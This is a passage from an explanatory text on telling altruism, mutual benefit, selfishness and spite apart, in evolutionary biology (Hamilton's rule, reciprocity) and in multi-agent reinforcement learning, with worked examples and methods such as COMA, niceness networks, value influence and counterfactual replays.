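| Method | Own effect of helping | Other effect of helping |
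|---|---|---|
| Compare the average payoffs of helpers and non-helpers, and of their partners | +2.3 | +4.3 |
| Regression on own and partner's behaviour | +0.2 | +4.2 |
| Switch a random non-helper to helping | −0.2 | +3.8 |
| Compare what helpers got with what they would have got by not helping | +0.8 | +4.8 |

The regression makes helping look like mutual benefit, while the experiment on non-helpers makes it look like altruism. Of the 40 non-helpers, 16 have a helping partner and would gain a point by switching. The other 24 have a non-helping partner and would lose a point, for an average of −0.2 across all 40. The regression also averages +1 and −1, but with weights of 60% and 40%, which match neither the helpers' mix of partners nor the non-helpers'. Okasha and Martens show that such weights are proportional to a helper's chance of having a helping partner (here 90%) and a non-helper's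 chance of having a non-helping one (here 60%).

Okasha and Martens also tried to rescue the regression cost, using an argument that the geneticist R. A. Fisher made in 1941 about substituting one gene for another. Fisher wanted to know the effect of a substitution in a population whose mating pattern stayed the same. Applied to the game, this means choosing which non-helpers to switch so that the pattern of pairing does not change. Let $P$ be the share of pairs in which both help, $R$ the share in which neither does, and $2Q$ the share of mixed pairs. Fisher's measure of the pattern is

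$$\lambda = \frac{Q^2}{PR}$$

In the example, keeping $\lambda$ constant means that 60% of the switched agents must have helping partners. The average change is then +0.2, which exactly matches the regression result. Relatedness $r$ also measures how far pairing departs from chance, but keeping $r$ constant would give a different answer. Fisher gave no independent reason for preferring $\lambda$, so Okasha and Martens conclude that the defence is not fully convincing.

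### Hamilton's rule with an extra term

With regression costs and benefits, Hamilton's rule, $rb > c$, holds exactly when selection favours the trait, whatever the payoffs are, but with counterfactual costs and benefits the rule can be wrong. Suppose helpers are very rare in the game above and $r = \tfrac{1}{4}$, as for half-siblings. Almost everyone is a non-helper, so the counterfactual cost is 1 and the benefit is 3. Since $\tfrac{1}{4} \times 3$ is less than 1, the rule predicts that helping will not spread. But a quarter of the helpers have a helping partner and get 4 points, while the rest get −1, so helpers average ¼ of a point. Non-helpers average 0, so helping does spread.

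According to van Veelen, such failures can only happen when the effect of cooperating depends on what others do. When helping together brings a bonus, biologists are unlikely to find failures in a stable population, because selection moves the population away from the point where the rule fails. When cooperation brings diminishing returns, a population can settle into a mix of cooperators and defectors at which the rule is still wrong. In one such game, the cost of cooperating is 0.1 if the other player defects and 1.9 if the other player cooperates.

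The regression version of Hamilton's rule is only guaranteed to hold if costs, benefits and relatedness all come from the same data on cooperative behaviour. Van Veelen discusses 12 explicit tests of the rule, all of which estimated costs and benefits with linear models, and 4 found apparent violations. A likely reason is that relatedness came from another source, such as gene sequencing.

A more informative rule keeps the bonus separate. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025), van Veelen derives a family of rules, one for each formula that might describe the payoffs. For this game, the condition for helping to spread is

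$$r\,b_{0,1} + r_{1,1}\,b_{1,1} > c, \qquad r_{1,1} = (1-r)\,p + r$$

where $c = 1$ is the cost, $b_{0,1} = 3$ is the ordinary benefit, and $b_{1,1} = 2$ is the bonus. When helpers are very rare, $p$ is close to 0 and the condition becomes $5r > 1$, which gives the right answer for half-siblings. The three payoff numbers stay at 1, 3 and 2 however many individuals help. Van Veelen treats a cost or benefit that changes with the make-up of the population as a symptom of the wrong formula.

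Using the wrong formula can give misleading estimates, as a simulation with 27,500 parents shows. In one dataset, a trait affected the number of offspring only through its square. A straight-line model estimated a linear effect of 0.984, when the true effect was 0. A model with both terms estimated 0.040 for the linear effect and 0.944 for the squared one, close to the true values of 0 and 1. Including the squared term did little harm when the true effect was purely linear, since the model estimated that term at only 0.016.

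Not everyone accepts that the original rule needs extending. A reviewer of van Veelen's first version objected that Hamilton's rule is already exact, so its fit can't be improved. Another reviewer pointed out that defenders of the regression method say they are describing a population, not inferring causes. But calling the coefficients "benefit" and "cost" is a problem, because those words imply causes. This second point matters most for classifying actions, because labels such as "helping" and "spiteful" are about what an action caused.

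Birch defends the general regression rule but concedes that it neither predicts evolution nor explains its causes. He compares it to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if they win more than 269 electoral votes. In his view, the rule's use is to organise explanations of why a trait spread. The trait may have spread because it benefited relatives, the actor or both, or because of something other than selection, such as chance. If a trait is costly to the actor and doesn't benefit relatives, selection cannot explain its spread. This is a good reason for biologists to keep the rule, but it gives no reason to prefer a regression when labelling a single agent's action, because it concerns how traits spread through populations.

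Birch also argues that adding up effects is a reasonable approximation when changes in behaviour are tiny. In the game above, suppose both players help 30% of the time. If one player raises its rate to 31%, it loses 0.004 points on average and its partner gains 0.036. If both do so, the interaction between the two changes adds only 0.0002 points to each player's average score. An agent that learns in small steps makes changes like these, so the approximation works better for a single training update than for a choice between helping and not helping.

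Another approach is to divide the bonus. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026), a recent defence of Hamilton's approach, credits half of it to the actor and half to the recipient. In a well-mixed population, that gives helping effects of 0/+4 in this game. Like the regression result, this describes neither of the two cases, but the effects add up. When both players help, they get 8 points in total, compared with 0 if neither does. With the bonus divided, each player's help is worth 4 points, so the total is also 8. The counterfactual effects of each player's help come to 6 points (+1 and +5), or 12 for the two players, because each is credited with the whole bonus. Dividing the bonus is therefore better for sharing credit for a joint result, while the counterfactual method is better for finding what one agent's choice changed.

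### Logged data on many agents

A researcher with logs of many agents' actions and rewards has much the same problem as a biologist with population data. Agents that run on the same model, or that were trained together, may act alike. If they also interact mainly with each other, helpers will have helpful partners more often than non-helpers do. In the 100 pairs above, helpers scored 2.3 points more than non-helpers, but most of that difference came from having partners who helped more often.

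Adding a term for the interaction solves this in a simple case. A regression with an $xy$ term, fitted to the 100 pairs, recovers the payoffs of −1, 3 and 2 exactly, because the logs contain all four combinations of actions and the formula has the right form. The researcher can then label each act of helping by what the partner did. The researcher can also test for van Veelen's symptom by fitting the formula separately to parts of the logs where helping is common and where it is rare, and checking whether the coefficients change.

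If partners always act alike, the logs contain only pairs in which both help, with a payoff of 4 each, and pairs in which neither does, with a payoff of 0. No formula can work out from these logs what would happen if one agent helped alone. To find out, someone has to change one agent's action while keeping the other's the same. Changing a program that both agents run is a different intervention, because it can change both actions at once. If it turns two non-helpers into two helpers, each gains 4 points, even though either would have lost a point by helping alone.

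A regression can also attribute benefits to an agent that did not cause them. Birch discusses a "hanger-on" trait, which leads its bearers to seek out and interact with successful individuals. The trait doesn't help those individuals, but it is correlated with their success, so the regression assigns it a positive benefit. An AI agent that always joined the best-performing team would look helpful for the same reason. Assigning agents to teams at random would correct this error, but adding an interaction term would not.

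Leaving out some of the agents involved causes a similar error. Van Veelen shows that if both siblings and cousins affect an animal's success, adding cousins to the regression can change the estimated cost of cooperating and the estimated benefit from siblings. Effects estimated from logs that record only pairs of agents can also be wrong if a third agent influences both partners' rewards.

Experimenters can avoid much of this by choosing who interacts with whom. Van Veelen cites a 2010 experiment on the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* as the closest thing to a proper test of Hamilton's rule. The experimenters mixed cooperators and defectors in chosen proportions and fitted a curve that allowed for interactions. This is an ideal way to measure how payoffs depend on the mix, but it cannot show which mixes occur in nature. With AI agents, researchers could measure payoffs in groups they assemble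 and use the logs to see how often each kind of group occurs.

### More than two agents

Switching one agent's action at a time can miss what several agents achieve together. Suppose five agents each get 4 points if at least three of them contribute to a shared project, and contributing costs 1 point. If exactly two others contribute, one more contribution gains the actor 3 points and each of the others 4, which is mutual benefit. In every other case, it costs the actor a point and changes nothing for anyone else. If four agents contribute, each contribution therefore has effects of −1/0, even though nobody would have received the 4 points if all four had held back. To measure their combined effect, a researcher has to switch several agents' actions together.

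An action can also help one recipient and harm another. Suppose an actor gives up 1 point, and as a result agent B gains 5 and agent C loses 4. This is altruism towards B and spite towards C. The total effect on others is +1, so the action counts as altruism, and the classification doesn't show C's loss. If C lost 6 instead, the total would be −1, and the same action would count as spite even though B still gained 5. In larger groups, the total can be positive even when most recipients lose. For example, an action that gives one agent 10 points and takes 1 point from each of nine others has a total effect of +1. Using the average instead of the total would not change the sign.

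Krupp (2013), in *How to distinguish altruism from spite (and why we should bother)*, examined the extreme case of a population that cannot grow, where more offspring for some individuals means fewer for others. The effects of any action, summed over everyone including the actor, are therefore zero, so actions cannot be sorted into the four categories. If the actor is counted separately, the combined effect on everyone else is always the opposite of the effect on the actor, so selfishness and altruism can occur but mutual benefit and spite cannot. The same is true of AI agents in a game whose payoffs always add up to the same total.

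Krupp's solution is to separate primary recipients, who take part in the interaction, from secondary recipients, who are affected only by the resulting change in competition. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases iron-collecting molecules that its neighbours can use and toxins that harm them. Both substances help some bacteria and harm others across a whole population of fixed size. If only primary recipients count, and making either substance lowers the producer's fitness, then making the iron-collecting molecules is altruistic and making the toxins is spiteful. Krupp argues that primary effects should take priority because they shape what an adaptation is for, and because secondary effects usually spread thinly over many individuals.

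These reasons are weaker for a small group of AI agents. Suppose agents A, B and C compete for a fixed number of jobs, and A tells B about a job that C would otherwise have taken. C is only a secondary recipient, but it bears the whole loss. Krupp's table also adds up the effects on all primary recipients, so a gain of 5 for one and a loss of 4 for another would still become +1. It is safer to report the effect on each recipient separately and give the total as well.

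## Immediate effects and effects over an agent's lifetime

An actor can give something up to help another and get more back later. Its action is altruism if we count only the immediate effects, but may be mutual benefit if we count effects over its lifetime. For example, a vampire bat that has fed sometimes regurgitates blood for a hungry member of its group. A bat can starve after a couple of days without food, so the meal may save the recipient's life. The donor has less food that night, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bats are more likely to share with those that have recently shared with them. The donor therefore improves its chance of getting a meal on a night when it finds nothing.

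### The case for counting a whole lifetime

West and colleagues define costs and benefits by an action's effect on lifetime reproduction. If a helpful action's later gain to the actor outweighs its early cost, they class it as mutual benefit. They want the label to show what kind of explanation a behaviour needs. A behaviour that increases the actor's lifetime reproduction can spread among unrelated individuals, while one that reduces it can spread only if the actor and recipient are related, as in Hamilton's rule. If biologists counted only immediate effects, "altruism" would cover both kinds of behaviour.

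Counting effects over a lifetime changes the label of a well-known idea. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that unrelated animals could evolve to take turns helping each other, and called this "reciprocal altruism". West and colleagues object that it isn't altruism, because an animal that avoids the cost of helping now will miss a larger benefit later. Hamilton also thought the name was wrong. West and colleagues suspect that the name led people to treat kinship and reciprocity as the two main explanations of altruism, although reciprocity explains a form of mutual benefit.

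Counting effects over a longer period can also change the labels of harmful actions. Punishing a cheat may at first leave both the punisher and the cheat worse off, which is spite. If the punishment makes the group more cooperative and the punisher gains overall, West and colleagues would call it selfish. In Coins, a selfish action can become spiteful. Suppose the red player takes a blue coin, and the blue player, who would otherwise have left red's coins alone, takes one in return. Red's action is selfish on the first step, when red gains 1 and blue loses 2. On the second step, blue gains 1 and red loses 2, so each player loses 1 overall and red's action counts as spite.

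### Reasons for counting immediate effects

The main argument for counting effects over a shorter period is practical. West and colleagues concede that future effects are often uncertain or impossible to observe, and that it can then be more useful to describe immediate effects. An animal that helps now may improve its chance of becoming the dominant breeder later, but an observer might see only the cost. Foster describes the same difficulty with animals that help raise their siblings, since most of them can still breed later. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* avoids the choice by using plain "cooperation" for behaviour with a momentary cost, because the proper label depends on why the behaviour occurs, which researchers are still trying to explain.

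Some biologists have required an immediate cost for a different reason, to separate reciprocity from actions that benefit the actor at once. *The Reciprocity Controversy* (Carter, 2014) discusses a 2009 objection that no supposed case of reciprocity had shown a net fitness cost at the time of helping. Critics did not accept spent energy, lost opportunities or a higher risk of death as sufficient evidence. Carter calls this demand a paradox. Fitness is a lifetime total, and reciprocity works by giving the helper a net gain over a lifetime, so researchers would have to show that the same behaviour reduces lifetime fitness.

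Artificial agents largely avoid this paradox because they receive a separate reward at each step. A researcher can therefore report a loss of 1 now separately from a gain of 3 later.

Immediate effects also show whether the actor depends on its partner's later behaviour. Carter describes experiments with pied flycatchers, small birds that join their neighbours to harass, or "mob", an owl. One pair had helped its neighbours against a fake owl, while the experimenters had held another pair captive so that it could not help. When owls later appeared at both pairs' nestboxes, the neighbours went to the pair that had helped in 30 of 32 trials. In a follow-up, birds whose nestboxes were 20 to 24 metres apart always helped, whatever their neighbours had done before. At 69 to 84 metres, they helped only neighbours that had helped them. According to Carter, driving off a nearby owl is worthwhile in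 itself, whereas helping against a distant one is an investment. Both kinds of help may be mutual benefit over a lifetime, but only helping against a distant owl leaves the helper worse off if its neighbours don't reciprocate.

### Four periods for a learning agent

For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, a researcher can count effects over at least four periods:

| Period | Effects that count | What stays fixed |
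|---|---|---|
| One step | The rewards on that step | Later effects are left out |
| Rest of the episode | Later rewards, including those that depend on how partners respond | Every agent's policy |
| Rest of training | Rewards in later episodes, as the agents adapt to one another | The rules by which they learn |
| Deployment | Rewards that the finished agent and its partners get in use | Usually the agent's own policy |

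The Q values in the earlier formulas cover the second period. They include retaliation by a partner that remembers what happened, but not a change in that partner's policy. The third period includes such changes. Over that period, classifying a policy or a learning rule is usually more practical than classifying a single action, which may be one of millions in a training run. The fourth period may bring new partners, and some of them may continue to learn even if the agent does not.

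West and colleagues argue for using lifetime effects because natural selection acts on lifetime reproduction. For an independently trained agent, the nearest equivalent to lifetime reproduction is the discounted return within an episode, because each update changes the policy to increase it. An action's label therefore depends on the discount factor.

### A favour repaid ten steps later

Suppose a favour costs the giver 1 point and gives the receiver 3. An actor does a favour now, and the recipient does one in return ten steps later. If the recipient would not otherwise have done so, the effects compared with doing nothing are

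$$\text{own effect} = -1 + 3\gamma^{10}, \qquad \text{other effect} = 3 - \gamma^{10}$$

| Discount factor γ | Own effect | Other effect | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | −0.41 | +2.80 | Altruism |
| 0.9 | +0.05 | +2.65 | Mutual benefit |
| 1 (no discounting) | +2 | +2 | Mutual benefit |

The favour's effect on the agent that does it changes sign at $\gamma = (1/3)^{1/10}$, or about 0.896. With $\gamma = 0.96$, the value Foerster and colleagues used for Coins, the favour counts as mutual benefit if the repayment comes within 26 steps, and as altruism if it takes longer.

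Near the threshold, a little doubt about repayment can change the label. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the favour counts as mutual benefit only if the chance of repayment is above about 96%.

The players give and receive the same points in every row of the table. Only the weight on later points differs, and engineers often choose that weight because it makes training work well. In some games, though, discounting reflects a real risk that the game will end early. If every step has a 10% chance of being the last, the game has a 35% chance of lasting until the repayment, and the expected own effect is +0.05 without any further discounting.

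The discount factor used in training is therefore the right one for predicting what an agent has an incentive to learn. The undiscounted total is better for finding out whether the agent ended up with more points. A study can report both the discounted and undiscounted totals, along with the immediate effects of −1/+3.

### Partners that learn

The label can depend on whether the partner's policy is fixed or the partner learns. Suppose a partner never helps in a game with many rounds where, as before, helping costs 1 and gives the other player 3. The actor's policy is to always help after a round in which the partner helped, and to help 10% of the time otherwise. The baseline is never helping.

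If the partner's policy stays fixed, the actor loses 0.1 points per round on average and the partner gains 0.3, so the actor's new policy is altruistic no matter how long the game lasts.

If the partner learns from its own reward, it has a reason to start helping. Each time it helps, it loses 1 point but raises the actor's chance of helping in the next round from 10% to 100%, which adds 2.7 points to its expected reward. Once the partner helps in more than about 5% of rounds, the actor does better than if it never helped. If the partner eventually helps in every round, both players get 2 points per round, and the actor's policy counts as mutual benefit.

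The fixed-partner result measures the policy's effect with the partner as it is now. A naive learner makes the same comparison at each update, so at the start it would find only the loss of 0.1. The learning-partner result includes the policy's influence on how the partner changes as it learns. To measure that influence, a researcher can train the partner against the new policy in one set of runs and against the baseline policy in another. The actor's policy has to stay fixed in both sets, because otherwise the actor might stop helping before the partner has had time to respond.

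### When selfish learning stops paying

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) examined whether learning from one's own payoff is a good rule in the long run. Each simulated player's strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the main game, cooperating cost a player 1 point and gave the other player 2. At each learning step, a player considered a small random change to its strategy and kept it if it served the player's objective.

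A selfish learner's objective was its own payoff. The alternative rule, "fairness-mediated team learning", had two objectives: to increase the players' total payoff and to reduce the difference between their payoffs. The probability of pursuing the total was

$$\omega = \exp\left(-\frac{(\pi_X - \pi_Y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\pi_X$ and $\pi_Y$ are the two payoffs and $\sigma$ was 0.1 in this game. With equal payoffs, a team learner always tries to increase the total. With a difference of 0.1 it does so 61% of the time, and with a difference of 0.3 only about 1% of the time. This limits how far a selfish partner can exploit it.

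McAvoy and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations from random starting strategies. Two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of runs, and most of the rest ended in mutual defection. With one team learner in the pair, most runs ended in mutual cooperation. When both players started by always defecting, two selfish learners never left mutual defection, but pairs with a team learner almost always did. The team learner began by cooperating occasionally, which reduced its payoff. It then made its cooperation depend on its partner's, until cooperating became the selfish partner's best option.

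The learning rules then competed in a simulated population in which rules with higher payoffs became more common. The outcome depended on how many learning steps the players took before their payoffs were compared. With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning won. With somewhat more, the winner depended on which rule was more common at the start. After about 60 steps, team learning could spread even from a small minority.

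These results imply that team learning with a selfish partner, compared with selfish learning, is altruism until about step 60 and mutual benefit after that. The study compared payoffs at a given point in learning rather than cumulative payoffs, so a team learner would not make up its earlier losses until some time after step 60.

In every game that McAvoy and colleagues studied, a selfish learner did at least as well as its team-learning partner. Team learning could still outcompete selfish learning because two selfish learners often did badly together. However, a learner that optimized only the total payoff did not succeed, because it tended to cooperate unconditionally while its selfish partner defected, and it never recovered the cost of cooperating.

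Team learning could not displace selfish learning in some games, where two selfish learners already reached the highest possible average payoff, although they might divide it unequally. The simulated players could reliably tell whether a change of strategy would serve their objective. Reinforcement-learning agents have to estimate this from noisy experience, so the figures of 20 and 60 steps don't apply to them.

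McAvoy and colleagues also re-analysed an experiment in which people played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a computer program without knowing what it was. The program was either "strongly generous" or "strongly extortionate", and people would have earned the most against either one by always cooperating. At first, they cooperated 31% of the time with both. By the end, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous program but only 33% with the extortionate one.

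Whether defecting against the extortionate program was selfish or spiteful depends on the period measured. In any single round, defecting was selfish because it gained the player 10 or 20 cents and cost the program 30 or 40. But the program's rules and the payoffs imply that a person who always cooperated would average about 19 cents a round and the program about 37, while always defecting would leave both with about 10. Always defecting was therefore spiteful over the whole game. McAvoy and colleagues attribute people's reluctance to cooperate to a concern for fairness, citing a finding that the difference between the programs disappeared when people knew they were playing a computer.

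### The lifetime of a language model

The meaning of "lifetime" is less clear for an agent built on a language model. In a common setup, the model's weights (the numbers set during training) stay the same after a session, and the next session starts without memory of the last unless someone has stored notes for it.

Suppose that on Monday such an agent gives up 1 point to help a supplier's agent. The supplier keeps records, and on Friday its agent gives 3 points to a new session of the same model. If we count each session as a separate agent, Monday's action was altruism, and Friday's session is another recipient. If we count the model over its whole deployment as one agent, the net effect on the agent is +2, and the action was mutual benefit.

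Treating each session as a separate agent accounts for Monday's session never receiving the repayment, but it would label a routine business investment as altruism whenever the return arrived in a later session. Treating all of a model's sessions as one agent can be too broad. If the same model worked for two competing companies at once, a gain for one company's session would count as an own effect of the other's. A compromise is to treat sessions as one agent if they share stored notes and work for the same user. The boundary would then depend on how people had set up the system, and could change if someone deleted the notes.

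West and colleagues' reason for counting lifetime effects does not settle the matter either. If the weights stay fixed, Friday's payment cannot have shaped the policy the agent followed when it helped on Monday. Only the model's training and the instructions and notes it received can explain that policy. Payoffs during deployment could still influence later models, for example if a developer trains a successor on records of these sessions or withdraws models that perform badly. But the successor would have different weights, so it is unclear whether its gains should count as effects on the original actor.

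## Estimating the effects with learned value functions and replays

After choosing a baseline and a period, a researcher has to estimate what each agent would have received under the baseline. A neural network can learn to predict this from past episodes, or the researcher can rerun the episode with a different action. Most of the methods below come from research on training teams of agents, which aimed to reward each agent for its own contribution. They need some changes before a researcher can use them to label actions.

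### Difference rewards and COMA

When several agents share one score, an agent that does nothing useful gets the same reward as the one that did all the work. A difference reward corrects this by subtracting the score that the team would have got without the agent:

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

Agent $i$'s difference reward is $G(z) - G(z_{-i})$, where $z$ is everything that happened, $G$ is the team's score, and $z_{-i}$ is what happened with agent $i$ removed. Suppose three warehouse robots collect 12 crates, and two of them would have collected 9 without the third. The third robot's difference reward is 3. If the team still collected 12 but the third robot had blocked a doorway, and the other two would have collected 13 without it, its difference reward would be −1.

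*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls an early version of this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees his town as it would have been if he had never been born. The calculation sets the agent's part of the record and everything that part affected to zero, and leaves the rest unchanged. It doesn't rerun the system, so the altered record may describe something that could never have happened. For example, it would not show another robot picking up the missing robot's crates.

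Later versions replace the agent's action with a default action. This usually takes a simulator, with a separate simulation for each agent, and someone has to choose the default. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoided both requirements with a method called COMA. It trains a single network, the centralised critic, to predict the team's return from the state and the actions of all the agents. For agent $i$, COMA then calculates

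$$A^i = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_b \pi^i(b)\,Q(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},b))$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the list of all the agents' actions, $\mathbf{a}^{-i}$ is the same list without agent $i$'s, and $\pi^i(b)$ is the probability that agent $i$ would have chosen action $b$. The baseline is therefore the agent's average behaviour, with the other agents' actions on that step held fixed. The critic gives the values of all the agent's possible actions in one pass, so the comparison costs little.

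Holding the other agents' actions fixed is useful for classification, because the effect of helping can depend on whether the partner helps too. But COMA is for teams that share one reward, so it estimates an action's effect on the whole team.

Engineers can also choose baselines much more freely for training than for labelling. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the direction of learning as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the agent's own action. Engineers can therefore use whichever such baseline gives the least noisy updates. In labelling, a different baseline can reverse the sign of an estimated effect and so change the label.

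### The niceness network

Eccles and colleagues estimated an effect on one particular agent instead of a team. Their experiments in 2019 used two kinds of agent. An "innovator" learned only from its own reward. An "imitator" also received a penalty when its recent behaviour was nicer or less nice to the innovator than the innovator's was to it. The niceness of an innovator's action $a$ was

$$n(s,a) = Q^{j}(s,a) - V^{j}(s)$$

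where $j$ is the imitator. The network learned both terms from the innovator's states and actions paired with the imitator's rewards. A running total of these scores, in which older actions counted for less, gave the innovator's recent niceness. To score its own behaviour, the imitator used the same network with the roles reversed, which only works if both agents have the same actions and payoffs.

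In Coins, Eccles and colleagues checked the network's predictions over 100 episodes. The average prediction was −0.35 when the innovator took a coin of the imitator's colour, −0.004 when it took one of its own colour and 0.007 when it took none. These signs are right, but the immediate loss from a wrongly taken coin is much larger, at 2 points. One likely reason for the gap is that the baseline, $V$, already includes some of the expected loss. If an innovator standing next to the coin takes it 80% of the time, $V$ includes 1.6 points of loss, and only 0.4 remains for the action itself. The network also gave low scores to moves towards the imitator's coins, which spread the harm over several steps, so looking only at the final step would underestimate it.

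Training with an imitator increased the total reward in Coins compared with two selfish agents, though the pair didn't cooperate as fully as Lerer and Peysakhovich's simulation-based agents. The other two games had five players, one innovator and four imitators:

- **Cleanup:** Players earn points by eating apples, but apples only grow if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river. With imitators present, the group cleaned far more and earned far more than a group of selfish agents. In one typical episode, the innovator periodically went to the river and several imitators followed.
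- **Harvest:** Apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and never grow back in a patch that players have stripped bare. Eccles and colleagues measured how far into the episode the average apple was eaten. Perfectly even harvesting would score 0.5, and selfish agents scored 0.1 because they ate nearly everything early. Groups with imitators also overharvested at first, but later in training they became more sustainable and earned more.

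The network's main weakness was that it had seen too few examples of the innovator's rare actions to predict their effects, so its scores for them were uninformative. Eccles and colleagues added a penalty that discouraged imitators from taking such actions. In Cleanup, this penalty achieved nothing by itself, but leaving it out made the results vary more from run to run. The penalty reduces imitators' use of these actions but doesn't improve the network's scores for them. This is a serious problem for classification, because the actions people most want to label, such as a rescue or an attack, may be rare. A researcher can collect more examples by making agents act at random in some episodes, or withhold a label when the training data contain too few similar actions.

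Eccles and colleagues also tested what happened without imitators. They put several copies of an innovator that had learned to clean the river together in Cleanup and let them continue learning. The copies soon cleaned less, and the group's reward fell. Cleaning had probably benefited the innovator only because imitators joined in. If so, cleaning was mutual benefit in the original group and altruism among the copies. The niceness score would be positive in both groups because it leaves out the effect on the actor.

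### Adding the actor's own effect

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, used a formula that can supply both effects. Their "value influence" of agent $i$ on agent $k$ is

$$Q^k(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_b \pi^i(b)\,Q^k(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},b))$$

This is COMA's formula with agent $k$'s return in place of the team's. The result is the other effect if $k$ is the recipient and the own effect if $k$ is the actor. Zhou and colleagues point out that the own effect equals COMA's advantage. A researcher therefore needs one critic for each agent's return and can put the same alternative actions into every critic.

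The game from the section on interactions shows that this is enough to produce all four labels. Helping costs 1 and gives the partner 3, and if both players help, each gets a bonus of 2. Suppose the actor helps half the time:

| Actor | Partner | Own effect | Other effect | Label | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Helps | +0.5 | +2.5 | Mutual benefit | +3 |
| Does not help | Helps | −0.5 | −2.5 | Spite | −3 |
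| Helps | Does not help | −0.5 | +1.5 | Altruism | +1 |
| Does not help | Does not help | +0.5 | −1.5 | Selfishness | −1 |

In the first row, the actor gets 4 points by helping and would have got 3 by not helping, for an average of 3.5. Its own effect is 4 − 3.5 = +0.5. The partner gets 4 points and would have got −1, for an average of 1.5, so the other effect is 4 − 1.5 = +2.5. If the two players shared their total score as a team, COMA would compute only the last column, which is positive for both kinds of helping.

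The baseline should average over only the actor's choices, because averaging over the partner's too can credit the actor for its partner's help. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, also trained a critic for each of two agents, but calculated each advantage as $Q(s,a,b) - V(s)$, where $V$ averages over both agents' actions. If both players in the game above help half the time, $V$ is 1.5 for each. When the partner helps and the actor doesn't, the actor gets 3 points, so its advantage is +1.5. That would make not helping look selfish, even though it lost the actor a point compared with helping.

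Duque and colleagues used advantages to train agents, not to label their actions. Their method multiplies the sum of an agent's own past advantages by the other agent's current advantage. Training then makes the agent more likely to do things that benefit the other if the interaction has gone well for the agent, and less likely if it has gone badly. The two signs combine in four ways, but these differ from Hamilton's four because one sign describes the past and the other describes the present action. In a prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned something close to tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applied the method to language models.

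Zhou and colleagues also wanted their agents, called Reciprocators, to return favours and harms. A Reciprocator keeps a running balance of how much its partner has helped or harmed it, minus what it has returned. Its bonus at each step is this balance multiplied by its own influence on the partner. It therefore gains by helping a partner that has helped it and by harming one that has harmed it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 a round and mutual defection gives −2, two selfish learners averaged −1.98. When a selfish learner played a Reciprocator, the selfish learner averaged −1.06 and the Reciprocator −1.03.

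In a version of the game where the agents learned from sampled rounds, the Reciprocator's cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the baseline, which was the partner's average behaviour. As the partner, a selfish learner, settled into cooperating, its actions became predictable and matched that average, so its measured influence fell towards zero. With little influence to reciprocate, the Reciprocator began to exploit its partner. The partner then defected more often, which made its influence measurable again and brought back cooperation.

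The problem described earlier with the average-behaviour baseline occurs here in a real training run. Zhou and colleagues estimated the baseline from several past episodes so that an opponent could not quickly change it, but this only delays the problem. For labelling, a researcher can instead average over a fixed policy, such as the agent's policy at the start of training. Steady helping then keeps its positive score, although the critics need enough examples of what happens after actions that the agent no longer takes.

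### Estimating effects from the recipient's side

Value influence requires access to every agent's rewards. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LASE, a method for agents that can see only their own rewards and part of the environment. Each agent uses its own critic to estimate how much another agent's action benefited it, compared with what that other agent usually does. To predict what the other agent usually does, it first estimates what that agent can see.

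The agent then divides this estimate by the range between the best and worst things the other agent could have done for it, and by the number of other agents. The result, which Kong and colleagues call a "social relationship", is the share of its own reward that the agent gives to the other agent. If the estimate is negative, the agent sets the share to zero, because a negative share would mean taking reward from the other agent.

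LASE therefore can't distinguish a harmful action from one with no effect. Dividing by the range also removes the size of the benefit. An action that gives the recipient 0.1 points can score as highly as one that gives it 10, if each was the best the actor could have done at the time. To classify actions, a researcher would use the estimate before either step. The recipient's critic would then give the effect on the recipient, and the actor's critic would give the effect on the actor.

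Kong and colleagues tested LASE in a four-player version of Cleanup. In one run, a single agent did all the cleaning and got no reward from the environment, while the other three ate the apples. The cleaner received the largest gifts, which narrowed the gap between its total reward and theirs. Counting only environment rewards, its full-time cleaning was probably altruism compared with cleaning for part of the episode and eating apples for the rest. With gifts included, it may have been mutual benefit. A study of agents that can give one another rewards should therefore report effects both before and after gifts.

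Another test put one LASE agent with three scripted partners. One always cleaned, one always went for apples, and one acted at random. The LASE agent gave more to the cleaner than to the apple-eater, so its estimates were good enough to tell helpful partners from unhelpful ones. The estimates also depended on the baseline. When Kong and colleagues replaced the predicted policy with one that chose every action equally often, the average share that agents gave away in Cleanup rose from 0.35 to 0.46.

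### Replaying an action

A replay measures the effects by letting both alternatives happen. It works as follows:

1. Save the complete state just before the action, including each agent's memory.
2. Make two copies. In one, the actor takes its original action, and in the other it takes the baseline action.
3. Run both copies to the end of the chosen period, using the same random seed in each. The agents keep their policies but can respond to whatever happens.
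4. Subtract each agent's return in the baseline copy from its return in the other copy.
5. Repeat with new seeds, then calculate the average difference and a 95% confidence interval for each agent.
6. Give the action one of the four labels only if both intervals exclude zero.

A simulation's random seed determines chance events, such as where coins appear. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) explains why both copies should use the same seed. If the two copies run independently, one may do better because of the action or because of a lucky coin. If they share a seed, much of the variation due to luck cancels out when the researcher subtracts one return from the other. If the two returns have a correlation of 0.9, sharing the seed reduces the number of replays needed by a factor of ten.

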